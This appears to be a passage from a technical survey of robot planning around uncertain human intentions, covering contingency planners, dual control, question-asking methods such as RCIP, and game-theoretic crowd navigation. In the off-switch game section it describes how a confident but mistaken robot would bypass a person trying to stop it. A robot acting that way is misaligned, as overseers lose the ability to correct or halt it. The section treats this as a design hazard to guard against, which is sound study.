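| Plan for the likeliest intent | 96.6 m | 1.06 m | 1.4 m/s² | 3.94% |

The contingency planner covered more ground than the single plan because it delayed braking. When it had to brake, it did so harder and closer to the other cars. That may be acceptable between cars, but a pedestrian would probably find it alarming. The collision rate in the last row isn't a whole number, so it can't be a share of 100 runs, and it is unclear how many crashes it represents.

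The researchers also varied the branching time. Branching earlier made the car faster but raised the highest risk it took. At 2 seconds or less, the planner sometimes found no plan within the risk limit and had to take the least risky one available. When the researchers gave the planner the exact moment when the other drivers' intentions became clear, which no real car could know, the car covered 91.7 metres, barely more than with the fixed 2.4 seconds. So at this junction the branching time had to be reasonable but not exact, though a time that suits one junction may be dangerous at another.

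Bouzidi and colleagues calculate the latest possible branching time for each situation. For every predicted movement of the other road users, their method finds a corridor, the set of positions the car can reach without a collision. It merges corridors that largely overlap to limit the number of branches. It then works backwards to find the last moment when the car can still continue safely in any remaining corridor. For the delivery robot at full speed, that moment is at 1.5 seconds.

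At one simulated junction, the car needed 1.7 seconds to be sure enough of what the others would do, but it could delay choosing between plans for only 0.9 seconds. The planner therefore replaced the faster corridor with a more cautious one, much as the delivery robot would slow to 1.2 m/s. In 100 simulated merges into traffic, the method succeeded 96 times and never collided. A planner that followed only the most likely prediction succeeded 87 times and collided 6 times. Another, which made a single plan for four predictions, also succeeded 87 times and gave up on the rest. Without calculating the latest branching time, the method still succeeded 94 times with no collisions, so the merges are good evidence for branching but provide little evidence about that calculation. The corridors also cover only the movements that a neural network predicted, so they do not protect a pedestrian who does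 something else.

A planner can also allow for errors in the probabilities it gives the branches. In *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control*, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) let the plan split several times and used nested CVaR to weigh the branches. A simulated car overtook another with $\alpha = 0.9$, which is close to the plain average, but stayed stuck behind it with $\alpha = 0.1$, as it did with a single plan for all possibilities. The plan splits at fixed intervals and the car learns nothing from what it has already seen, which Chen and colleagues list as weaknesses.

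Their car nudged forward before overtaking because its model predicted that this would make the other driver less likely to change lanes. Besides moving to influence what a person does, a robot can move to find out what the person already intends to do.

### Moving to find out

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described *dual control*, in which a controller's actions both do the job and provide missing information. An action has a dual effect if it can change how uncertain the robot will be later.

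Suppose the delivery robot rolls forward a little and stops, which takes 1 second. People who mean to cross hesitate or hurry, while the others ignore it, so the robot can now read their intent correctly 99 per cent of the time. Its expected loss is 1 second for the movement plus 1.06 seconds for the choice that follows, or 2.06 seconds in total. That is less than the 4 seconds for creeping or the 3.44 seconds for reading the person's feet, even though reading the feet adds no loss of its own.

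The easiest way to make a planner do this is to reward it for learning. An *explicit* dual controller adds a bonus of $\lambda\,(H(b_k) - H(b_{k+1}))$ at each step. Here $H(b)$ is the entropy of the belief, a measure of its uncertainty, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer must tune. But the bonus also rewards learning that doesn't change what the robot does. The cue that was right 85 per cent of the time removes about a third of the entropy in the robot's belief, but it has no value because the robot creeps anyway. With a large enough $\lambda$, the robot would still spend time getting the cue.

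An *implicit* dual controller needs no bonus, because the Bellman equation for a POMDP already includes the beliefs the robot will hold later. Its solution therefore probes people exactly as much as is worthwhile. Nobody can solve the equation exactly for most real problems, so *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) approximates the solution with a tree of sampled futures. For the first few steps, the tree branches and the planner computes how each imagined observation would change the robot's belief. After that, the branches continue without splitting or updating the belief, which keeps the tree small. The robot's planned movement affects what it will see in each branch, so the planner can find useful probes that nobody specified in advance.

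In a simulation, a car tried to overtake a driver whose attentiveness and preferred lane were unknown to it. In one run, the car using dual control approached along the centre of the road. This improved its estimate of the driver's preferred lane and left it room to swerve when that preference later changed. The planners without dual control all crashed in that run. In another run, the planner with dual control overtook in 6 seconds, while one of the others was still behind the driver after 10 because it never inferred that the driver would make room.

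In 100 runs at each setting, both kinds of dual control balanced collisions and performance better than the planners without it. The implicit version performed better than the explicit one, even after the researchers had tuned the bonus, and its collision rate stayed below 15 per cent at every setting. That is fair for a deliberately difficult simulation but far too high for a road. The planner penalised collisions but did not rule them out.

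The test also favoured the method, because the simulated drivers followed the same kind of game model that the planner used to predict them. The planner was also slow, taking 0.48 seconds on average to choose each action with one other person and 4 seconds with three, while the simulation moved in steps of 0.2 seconds.

When a car probes someone's intentions by driving close enough to make them react, it puts that person at risk, or at least frightens them, to resolve its own uncertainty. Faster computers won't remove this objection. The penalty for a collision accounts for the risk but not the fright. A designer can add a penalty for startling people, which would often make a chime or a pause the better choice.

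### Leaving the decision to the person

The value of information also explains why a robot might let a person overrule it. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell published in 2017, a robot considers an action without knowing whether the person wants it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

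Suppose a robot is deciding whether to clear a desk, including the papers on it. Clearing the desk is worth +10 if the person wants it clear and −20 if they need the papers (higher numbers are now better). The robot puts the probability that they want a clear desk at 0.6.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear the desk | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never makes mistakes | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
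| Defer to a person who makes mistakes 20% of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 |

An infallible person allows the action only when its value $U$ is positive, so deferring is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. This is never less than $\max(E[U],0)$, the most the robot can expect if it decides alone. The robot therefore has a reason of its own not to disable the switch, because the person's decision carries information the robot lacks.

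The result depends on the robot being unsure. If its belief that the person wants a clear desk were 0.9, clearing it at once would be worth 7. Deferring to the person who errs 20 per cent of the time would be worth 6.8, so the robot would go ahead without them. This is reasonable if the 0.9 is accurate, but a robot that is confident and wrong will bypass the person when they most need to stop it. To guard against this, a designer can wire the switch so that the robot's planner has no control over it. The person's authority then doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of how often they make mistakes.

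In the game, switching off also has a value of zero. But for a robot arm holding a pan of boiling water, stopping suddenly may be one of the worse options.

### Caution about what a person prefers

When nobody is there to ask, the robot has to act on preferences it has learned from watching people or from a designer's instructions. Several possible sets of preferences will usually fit that evidence. The robot can average over them or use a tail risk measure to guard against those under which its action would turn out badly.

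Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that the person wants a clear desk, and can also take away just the dirty cups.

| Action | Value if they want a clear desk | Value if they need the papers | Average | Average over the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| Take only the cups | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that considers only the average over all cases throws the papers away. A robot that gives the worst tenth of cases a weight of more than 0.11, and gives the average the remaining weight, takes only the cups. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, by Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik (2020), combines the average and the worst cases in a similar way for robots that learn from demonstrations. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), applies similar caution to instructions.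 It treats a designer's stated goal as evidence of what they meant, so a robot can avoid lava that the designer didn't think to mention.

Unlike the average, the tail measure has the weakness that its ranking of the actions can change when all of one person's values shift by the same amount. Suppose the learning method had given the three actions values of −20, −26 and −30, instead of 10, 4 and 0, for the person who wants a clear desk. Each value is 30 lower, so this person's preferences are the same, and the average still ranks the actions in the same order. But the worst tenth is now −20 for clearing everything and −26 for taking only the cups, so the cautious robot throws away the papers.

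This can happen in practice, because watching what people choose reveals only differences in value. The designer can avoid this by giving one reference action, such as doing nothing, a value of zero for every candidate. The designer must then decide what counts as doing nothing, which is harder in the middle of a road than at a desk.

### Asking when more than one action remains

If someone is there to answer, the robot needs a rule for when to ask. In *risk-calibrated interactive planning* (RCIP), the method of Lidard and colleagues, a predictor gives each possible intent a confidence score. The planner finds the best action for each intent, adds up the scores of intents that share an action, and keeps the actions whose totals reach a threshold. If one action remains, the robot takes it, and if several remain, it asks the person what they want. If none remain, it stops and the task fails.

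For the carrot that could go with the vegetables or the orange things, the scores might be 0.55 for "vegetables", 0.15 for "produce", 0.25 for "orange things" and 0.05 for "toys". The first two mean the same bin, so that bin scores 0.70. With a threshold of 0.2, two bins remain and the robot asks, but with a threshold of 0.3, only the vegetable bin remains and the robot puts the carrot there.

The scores may be badly wrong, so the threshold has to come from data. For each possible setting, *Learn-then-Test*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2021, tests the hypothesis that the robot leaves out the right action more often than a limit $\alpha$ allows. An engineer uses a setting only if the recorded data reject that hypothesis.

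In the hallway test described below, the limit was 15 per cent and there were 400 recorded encounters. A setting that just broke the limit would leave out the right action about 60 times. The chance of it doing so 43 times or fewer is less than 1 per cent, so an engineer who accepts a 1 per cent risk of error could approve a setting with 43 misses but not one with 55. Lidard and colleagues use a somewhat stricter test.

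They tried 2,000 thresholds with each of five *temperatures*, which make the predictor's scores more even or more extreme. Some of these 10,000 settings will look safe by luck. The method reduces this problem by testing settings in an order fixed beforehand, so the engineer can't search them all for a lucky one. For a task with many steps, it uses the lowest score that the right action gets at any step, so the limit covers the whole task.

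An engineer can also limit how often the robot asks and keep only the settings that pass both tests. In the hallway experiment, tightening both limits eventually left no valid setting, which is useful to know before deploying the robot.

### What the robot gained by asking

In the hallway test, a simulated robot car and a car driven by a simulated person had to swap ends of a room. Five passages connected the ends, each wide enough for one car. The person picked a passage at random, and the robot could ask which one.

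| Method | Plans that succeeded | Plans in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|
| RCIP | 86% | 27% |
| KnowNo | 87% | 58% |
| Threshold on uncalibrated scores | 86% | 54% |
| Ask when the scores are spread out | 61% | 3% |
| Never ask | 59% | 0% |

KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that plan with language models, also has the robot ask when more than one option remains, but it sets the threshold by conformal prediction and does not adjust the predictor's other settings. RCIP succeeded about as often with fewer than half the questions, probably because it chooses the temperature as well as the threshold. Running KnowNo with the temperature that RCIP chose would help test this explanation.

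Other results are harder to interpret. In a simulated house, where the robot had to keep a safe distance from a person tidying up, RCIP succeeded in 86 per cent of plans, compared with 61 per cent without help. The robot asked in almost none of those plans, so asking can't explain the 25-point difference, and something else must have differed between the two conditions. In the hallway with a better predictor, success also rose sharply, from 68 to 87 per cent, though the robot asked in only 4 per cent of plans.

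RCIP reduced the number of questions by less in tests with real robot arms. When an arm sorted household objects with a vision-language model as its predictor, RCIP succeeded in 76 per cent of plans and asked in 87 per cent, compared with 75 and 98 per cent for KnowNo. When two arms took an object from a person and had to choose a bin, RCIP had the right plan in 75 per cent of cases and asked in 85 per cent. The rule that asks when the scores are spread out had the right plan in 94 per cent and asked in 88 per cent, which many users would prefer.

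The guarantee covers which action the robot chooses, not whether it carries that action out successfully. In a sample of 30 of the two-arm tasks, the arms completed only 67 per cent of them. The limits of 15 and 25 per cent on the chance of leaving out the right action are also far too loose for anything that could injure someone. Stricter limits would need more recordings, and a robot with a weak predictor might ask nearly every time.

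### Which questions to ask

RCIP decides whether to ask but not which of several questions to ask first. *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a search-and-rescue drone that takes spoken instructions. It may be unclear which box holds the medicine, or whether the drone can fly through smoke or past a net. The drone's planner first settles the target, asking the operator if necessary, and then finds the shortest route for every combination of passable and blocked obstacles. It ignores any obstacle that doesn't affect the choice of route.

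The planner then chooses which obstacles to ask about. If $s$ is what it knows so far and $U$ is the set of obstacles in the next question, the lowest expected cost of asking is

$$V(s) = \min_U\bigl\{\lambda_1 + |U|\lambda_2 + E[V(s')]\bigr\},$$

where $s'$ is what it will know after the answer. Each interruption costs $\lambda_1 = 10$ and each obstacle in it costs $\lambda_2 = 1$. The cost is zero once only one route fits the answers.

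Suppose a drone's shortest route goes through smoke, the next shortest passes a net, and the longest is clear. If the smoke and the net each have an even chance of being passable, asking about both at once carries a penalty of 12. Asking about the smoke first, and about the net only if the smoke is impassable, carries an average penalty of 11 + 0.5 × 11 = 16.5. If the smoke is 95 per cent likely to be passable, the average penalty for asking about it first falls to 11.55, so the drone should ask about the net only if the smoke turns out to be impassable.

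In tests with a real drone and three spoken commands, the planner succeeded every time and asked an average of 1.3 questions. A version that asked about every uncertainty also succeeded every time but asked an average of 2.7, and one that never asked succeeded with only one of the commands. The researchers flew each method once per command, so each success rate comes from only three flights. Their 25 simulated scenarios are better evidence. Both methods that asked questions succeeded in all of them, while the one that never asked succeeded in 71 per cent of simple cases and 40 per cent of complex ones.

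The planner asks only if the answer could change its route, but it doesn't account for how much the route would change. If the clear route were a metre longer than the one through the smoke, the planner would still interrupt the operator to find out whether it could save that metre. A planner that used the value of information would take the longer route without asking.

Fang and colleagues also built a mode in which the drone never asks. It estimates which task a person is heading for from their distance and direction. If the task needs two, the drone joins them; otherwise it does something else. With a person steering a ground robot, this mode finished the work 25 per cent faster than a drone that ignored the person and went to the nearest unfinished task. The type of task determines which mode the system uses. The researchers leave to future work a robot that watches first and asks only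 when watching isn't enough.

### Burdened people and mistaken answers

Whether a robot should ask depends on whose time the designer counts. The delivery robot's chime takes 1.5 seconds of the robot's time and gives it information worth 3.2 seconds. If the annoyance to the person equals more than 1.7 seconds of delay, the robot should creep instead. If each of the 5,000 delivery robots in the United States chimed at 100 meetings a day, they would chime 500,000 times a day, about 450,000 of them at people who were never going to move. An operator who hired a drone may accept being interrupted, but people on a pavement have not agreed to it.

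People who are asked the same question all day could stop thinking about it, so asking often may also make their answers worse. With the original figures for the desk, deferring is no longer worthwhile if the person is wrong more than 43 per cent of the time.

RCIP and Fang and colleagues' planner both assume that the person's answer is always right. If one answer in five were wrong and every wrong answer ruined the plan, RCIP's success rate in the hallway test would fall from 86 per cent to about 81, below the 85 per cent that its limit was meant to ensure. KnowNo's would fall from 87 per cent to about 75, because it asks for help twice as often. A robot that asks less often is therefore less vulnerable to people's mistakes, as well as interrupting them less.

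A better remedy is to treat an answer as evidence. Suppose that throwing away papers the person needs is worth −100 instead of −20, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.6 that they want a clear desk. After a "yes" from someone who errs one time in five, its belief rises to 0.86. Clearing the desk is still worth about −6 on average, so the robot should ask again. A second "yes" raises the belief to 0.96 and makes clearing the desk worth 5.6. This works only if errors in the two answers are independent, and someone who misheard the question once may well mishear it again. Pointing at the papers before asking would probably help more than repeating the question.

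## People who react to the robot

Most of the planners described so far predict where people will go and then plan around the prediction. They don't account for people's reactions to the robot, such as slowing down, stepping aside or hurrying across in front of it. As a result, they may find no acceptable path.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied the freezing robot problem in planners that predict each person's movement separately. In a busy place, every path forward soon crosses an area where someone might be, so the robot stops or makes a wide, unnecessary detour. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes a run in which a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people, although the people were passing one another without trouble.

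### Why sharper predictions are not enough

If uncertainty fills the space, better predictions seem the obvious remedy. Trautman shows that in a dense crowd even perfect ones fail. Suppose the planner knew exactly where each of $n$ people would walk. The cost of its best path would be

$$\min_{f_R} c(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n),$$

where $f_R$ is the robot's path and $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the people's fixed paths. Each extra person takes up space and never makes any, so this minimum can only stay the same or rise. Uncertainty about the paths makes it higher still.

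Suppose two people walk side by side towards the delivery robot on a pavement 2.4 metres wide. Each takes up half a metre, leaving gaps of 0.5 metres on either side of them and 0.4 metres between them. The robot is 0.6 metres wide, so it can't pass. If each person moves 0.3 metres outwards, the middle gap grows to a metre and the robot can get through. A planner that predicts exactly where the two would walk on an empty pavement will still stop, because it can't represent them moving apart in response to the robot.

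### Predicting everyone together

Trautman considers two ways to include people's reactions. One is to predict what people will do given the robot's path, assuming they will give way. He rejects this because the robot would act as if it controlled the crowd, which would make it "overaggressive". The objection is weaker for learned forecasts that depend on the robot's plan, like those of Nishimura and colleagues, if people in the training data don't always give way.

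Trautman prefers to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everyone's paths jointly:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n) \propto \prod_{\text{pairs}}\ \prod_t \left(1 - \alpha e^{-d_t^2/2h^2}\right) \times p(f_R)\,p(f_1)\cdots p(f_n).$$

The terms on the right are separate predictions for the robot and each person. The factor in brackets makes a combination of paths unlikely if any two of the paths come close together. Here $d_t$ is the distance between the two at time $t$, and the constants $\alpha$ and $h$ set the strength and range of the effect. The robot finds the most likely combination, takes the first step of its own path and then predicts again.

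Suppose a robot and a person approach head-on. Taken separately, the robot has a 0.95 probability of going straight and the person 0.9. They would be 0.2 metres apart at the closest point if both went straight, 1 metre if one stepped aside and 1.5 metres if both did. Counting only that moment, with $\alpha = 0.99$ and $h = 0.5$ metres, the joint prediction is:

| Robot | Person | Separate predictions multiplied | Closeness factor | Joint probability |
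|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.855 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Straight | Steps aside | 0.095 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Steps aside | Straight | 0.045 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Steps aside | Steps aside | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The probability that the person steps aside has risen from 0.1 to about 0.44, although the robot has seen no sign that they will. The robot goes straight because in the most likely combination the person steps aside. It ignores the 0.37 probability that neither steps aside, which would weigh heavily in an expected-cost calculation. The choice also depends on how strongly the designer makes the robot favor its route. If the robot's separate probability of going straight were 0.8, the robot would step aside in the most likely combination.

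Trautman answers that observations eventually override the assumption of cooperation. As someone comes closer without making way, the model gives more weight to the possibility that they will keep going, and the robot goes round them. Like any planner that relies on replanning, this one works only if the robot still has room to react.

### A lunchtime trial

The main evidence comes from *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, in which Trautman, Ma and colleagues sent a robot across 6 metres of lunchtime crowd in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. They completed 488 runs over about three months. People hardly noticed the first version of the robot, so the researchers gave it a body the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it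 and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

The planners that predicted people jointly had far fewer unsafe runs, but they tended to meet less dense crowds. The last column makes a rough correction for this, using the paper's counts at each density to estimate how each planner would have done in the mix of crowds that the separate-prediction planner met.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, same mix of crowds |
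|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions, several possible goals | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint prediction, one goal each | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint prediction, several possible goals | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Joint prediction still does better in the corrected figures, but by a factor of about two instead of the more than three that the paper reports. The corrected figures are uncertain because the best planner had only five runs in the densest crowds, all unsafe.

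The planner with separate predictions often crept along the walls, and many of its runs failed because the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to stay that close to them. A simpler planner, which moved straight ahead and slowed for anyone in the way, was always safe but made no progress in crowds above 0.55 people per square metre. At most densities, the best joint planner was nearly as quick as human operators steering by remote control.

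Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the safety operator, who stayed within a few metres of the robot, probably affected how people behaved. Some may have made way for the operator rather than the robot. That would help any planner, but most of all the one that relied on people making way.

### Later tests

A later experiment makes the case for joint prediction less clear. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) uses a robot that balances on a ball to compare a neural network that predicts several people's movements jointly against the assumption that everyone keeps a constant velocity. When three people crossed a small room normally, the network's average error was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.39 for constant velocity. But the robot was no safer or faster with the network, either in this test or when a person walked straight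 at it or suddenly turned back.

The network's advantage in accuracy may be smaller than it looks, since the 0.26 appears to measure only the closest of 20 forecasts. With a single forecast, the network did slightly better than constant velocity in the normal test and worse in the other two. The room also held at most three people in 16 square metres, so there was usually a way through without anyone's help. The experiment is good evidence that more accurate forecasts alone don't make a robot navigate better, but we can learn little from it about crowds dense enough to make a robot freeze.

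In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) tried a remedy that doesn't rely on cooperation. Their robot predicts where it would freeze or get in people's way and steers round that zone early. They report over 80 per cent less freezing in challenging scenarios. Such a detour needs free space, which a packed cafeteria may not have.

### If the person does not stop

Relying on people to cooperate can be dangerous. Suppose, for example, that the delivery robot's designer believes nine in ten people who meant to cross will stop for the robot when it moves, whether it goes or creeps. The designer would then estimate the chance of a collision when it goes as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002.

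| What people who meant to cross do | Go | Creep | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Nine in ten stop | 2 | 3.1 | 8 |

Going is now the best choice. But if the belief is wrong and nobody stops, the robot will hit 20 people in 1,000 meetings instead of the two it predicts. If the designer is unsure which row of the table is true, going has the lowest expected loss only when the probability of the second row is above 94 per cent.

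Recordings from a robot that has always crept or waited don't show how people respond to one that keeps going. For the same reason, a calibrated safety margin becomes unreliable once the robot's behaviour changes.

Even when people stop, the robot benefits partly by delaying them. In 1,000 meetings, about 90 people who meant to cross now wait for the robot, and the table does not include their delay.

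### The robot as leader

A model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, includes the person's losses as well as the robot's. Suppose the robot meets someone who intends to cross. In this simplified game, the robot can only go or wait, and the person can only cross or stop. The person loses 5 seconds by stopping, and a collision counts as a loss of 1,000 seconds for each of them. Each cell of the table gives the robot's expected loss, then the person's.

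| | Person crosses | Person stops |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | 200, 200 | 0, 5 |
| Robot waits | 8, 0 | 8, 5 |

In a *leader-follower* model, also known as a Stackelberg game, the robot commits to an action and the person picks the best response. Writing $C_R$ and $C_H$ for the costs of the robot and the person, and $u_R$ and $u_H$ for their actions,

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\min_{u_H} C_H(u_R,u_H), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R} C_R\bigl(u_R,\,u_H^*(u_R)\bigr).$$

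If the robot goes, the person's best response is to stop, and the robot loses nothing. If the robot waits, the person crosses and the robot loses 8 seconds, so the robot, as the leader, goes.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) planned a self-driving car's movements in this way in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They assumed that the human driver knows the car's planned movements and responds to them. The plan also depends on what the driver values, which they estimated by treating drivers as noisily optimal, much as in the Boltzmann model.

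A car that treated the other driver as a moving obstacle merged behind them. With the leader-follower model, it merged in front because the model predicted that the driver would brake. In other cases the car blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, or backed up slightly at a junction so that the driver would go first. These signals came from the optimisation, and the researchers programmed none of them. Their user study suggests that such a car can change what people do, but a planner that influences most drivers may still be unsafe around the few who don't respond.

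In the example, the robot should lead only if it estimates a more than 96 per cent chance that the person will respond, because leading has an expected loss of 200 seconds if the person doesn't. Someone who is looking at their phone and hasn't seen the robot can't respond to it.

*SICNav* (2023) applies a similar idea to crowds without assuming that people know the robot's whole plan. Its planner optimises the robot's path and people's responses together, modelling people as short-sighted collision avoiders who follow a fixed rule for sharing the work of avoidance. The method still depends on people following that rule. Trautman and colleagues tried a planner based on a related rule in the cafeteria and dropped it, partly because people don't choose their speeds the way it assumes. With noisy tracking, the planner also failed to respond to a single person walking straight at the robot.

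### Planners on an equal footing

In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side leads. Each action is the best reply to the other:

$$u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R} C_R(u_R,u_H^*), \qquad u_H^* = \arg\min_{u_H} C_H(u_R^*,u_H).$$

The model assumes that each side correctly predicts the other's actions, usually because both know each other's objectives and reason in the same way. Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, consider this more natural for crowds than a leader-follower model, because people and robots choose at the same time and with equal status. They criticise earlier joint predictions for assuming that everyone in the crowd cooperates towards one shared objective, whereas people in a game make room only when it serves their own.

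The example has two equilibria in which each side picks a definite action. Either the robot goes and the person stops, or the robot waits and the person crosses. In a third, *mixed* equilibrium, 2.5 per cent of robots go and 4 per cent of people cross. At those shares, a robot loses 8 seconds on average whether it goes or waits, and a person loses 5 whether they cross or stop, so nobody gains by changing. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

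Sun and colleagues argue that an equilibrium of definite actions is too assertive, because the robot then expects people to follow the predicted paths exactly. Theirs is a mixed equilibrium over whole paths. Each person or robot $i$ chooses a distribution of paths $p_i$ that minimises

$$E[\text{collision risk}] + D(p_i, p_i^0),$$

where $D$ measures how far $p_i$ departs from $p_i^0$, the distribution the person or robot would normally follow. For this particular game, the researchers prove that repeated Bayesian updates lead to an equilibrium, and the calculation is fast enough for a small computer on board the robot. They report that the method was consistently safer and more efficient than its rivals in simulations and on recordings of pedestrians, where it matched human performance. They also ran it on a four-legged robot among people. Recorded pedestrians can't react to a new path,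 though, so success on recordings doesn't show that people will make room as the equilibrium predicts.

### Keeping several intents open in a game

The games so far assume that the robot knows what the person wants. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, combine a game with a contingency plan. With $b(i)$ as the belief in intent $i$, the robot chooses a plan $u_R^i$ for each intent to minimise

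$$\sum_i b(i)\,C_R(u_R^i,u_H^i),$$

and the plans must be identical up to the branching time. Meanwhile, an imagined person with each intent minimises their own cost:

$$u_H^i = \arg\min_{u_H} C_H^i(u_R^i,u_H).$$

The model assumes that the person knows their own intent and anticipates what the robot will do once it has recognised that intent, so only the robot is uncertain. In one scenario, the robot is a car approaching someone in the middle of the road who may walk on or turn back. The car can ease forward in a way that suits both possibilities, then pass on whichever side becomes free.

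Peters and colleagues simulated this encounter and an overtaking manoeuvre from 70 starting positions, with people whose movements were more or less predictable.

| How the car handled intent | Failures | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Game with only the likeliest intent | Significantly more than the two games below | – |
| Constant-velocity prediction, no game | Significantly more than the two games below | – |
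| Game with all intents, expecting to learn nothing | Below 1% | Overcautious |
| Contingency game with an estimated branching time | Below 1% | Better |

Considering more than one intent made the car safer, and expecting to learn the intent made it more efficient, though the efficiency gain depended on a good estimate of the branching time. The test doesn't show how much the game itself helped, because the researchers didn't include a contingency planner that predicted people's behaviour without a game. They also generated the simulated people's behaviour by solving the same kind of game, with a rule against collisions that bound both the people and the car. A real pedestrian may not know the rule or may ignore it.

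The method also slows down as people are added, because it has to consider combinations of their intents. Four people with three possible intents each give 81 combinations.

### When both sides are cautious

A player can also use a risk measure in place of average cost. Each side then minimises its own measure:

$$u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R} \rho_R\bigl[C_R(u_R,u_H^*)\bigr], \qquad u_H^* = \arg\min_{u_H} \rho_H\bigl[C_H(u_R^*,u_H)\bigr].$$

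In the example, a robot that minimises average cost goes if fewer than 4 per cent of people who mean to cross would step out in front of it. If it minimises CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit falls to 0.4 per cent. An equally cautious person crosses only if fewer than 0.25 per cent of robots would keep going, down from 2.5 per cent. A cautious side tends to give way if the other is not cautious. If both are cautious, they may wait for each other, which is safe but wastes time.

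Caution also removes the guarantee of a mixed equilibrium. Nash's proof applies to players who minimise average cost, and such players don't mind tossing a coin between two equally good actions. A player who minimises CVaR may prefer either action to the coin toss. If 0.4 per cent of people cross, going and waiting both have a CVaR of 8 seconds, but tossing a coin between them has a CVaR of about 12 seconds. Some games between such players may therefore have no equilibrium.

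If the shares describe a whole population in which each robot and person makes a definite choice, a mixed equilibrium still exists here. The share of people who cross must make going and waiting equally good for robots. When designers make the robots more cautious, that share falls from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent, so people would cross less often in front of a robot that is more likely to stop for them. Few people would expect this, which is a good reason not to use the mixed equilibrium to forecast how the public will respond to a change in design.

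A robot in such a game also needs to know the person's attitude to risk. The ten drivers that Singh and colleagues tested differed greatly in this, and if prospect-theory models are right, people may not minimise any kind of average.

### People who are playing a different game

The most common objection to these models is that people at a kerb don't solve equations. A defender can reply that habit may lead people to an equilibrium without calculation, as when everyone in a corridor keeps to the same side. But habits take time to form, and a pedestrian who has never met a delivery robot has no habits for dealing with one.

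Having several equilibria is a more serious problem, because the robot and the person may act on different ones. If the robot goes because it expects the person to stop, and the person crosses because they expect the robot to wait, both face a 0.2 chance of a collision, even though each made the right choice given what they expected. A milder version happens when two people meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side.

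The robot can treat the person's way of reasoning as another hidden variable. Hu and Fisac describe four possibilities, which the robot tells apart by Bayes' rule as it watches the person. In the example, they lead to these actions:

| What the person expects of the robot | Person's action |
|---|---|
| Its equilibrium action | Depends on which equilibrium they have in mind |
| The action that is worst for them | Stops |
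| The action that is best for them | Crosses |
| Nothing, because they ignore it | Crosses |

The robot can safely go in front of a person only if that person expects the worst or has the right equilibrium in mind. Considering a list of ways the person might reason makes the game model much less brittle, and it leaves the robot little reason to act as leader until the person has shown how they reason. The list can still be incomplete, and the person may not show how they reason until it is too late for the robot to stop.

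### Robots that push people aside

A robot whose cost function leaves out the person's delay will make people wait whenever it can. A designer can add the person's cost with a weight $w$ and have the robot minimise $C_R + wC_H$. In the example, going then has a cost of $5w$, because the person stops, and waiting has a cost of 8, so the robot waits if $w$ is above 1.6. If the designer values a pedestrian's second as much as the robot's, $w$ is 1 and the robot still makes the pedestrian stop. Anyone who thinks that people should have priority on a pavement needs a higher weight, or a rule that the robot gives way whatever the delay.

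A robot may also learn to push people aside without anyone intending it. Poddar and colleagues cite earlier work on simulated crowds that followed a standard avoidance rule. An agent that made no attempt to avoid anyone was safer than agents that followed the rule, because the others always got out of its way. A robot trained in such a simulation could learn that ignoring people is safe. On a real pavement, people might well step back from a heavy machine that doesn't slow down, and recordings of them doing so would seem to confirm this. But the recordings wouldn't show whether people minded or how close they came to being hit.

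### People who know that the robot will stop

People can also have the advantage over the robot. In the example, if they are sure that the robot will wait, their best action is to cross. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) analyses street crossings as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he explains that pedestrians today usually give way to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or not looking. If cars reliably stop, pedestrians can cross whenever a car has enough room to brake.

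The conclusion comes from a model, so it shows what people would have reason to do, not how many would do it. In one harmless case from the cafeteria trial, someone inspecting the robot noticed that it turned on the spot to look for a clear path, and kept moving around to stay in front of it.

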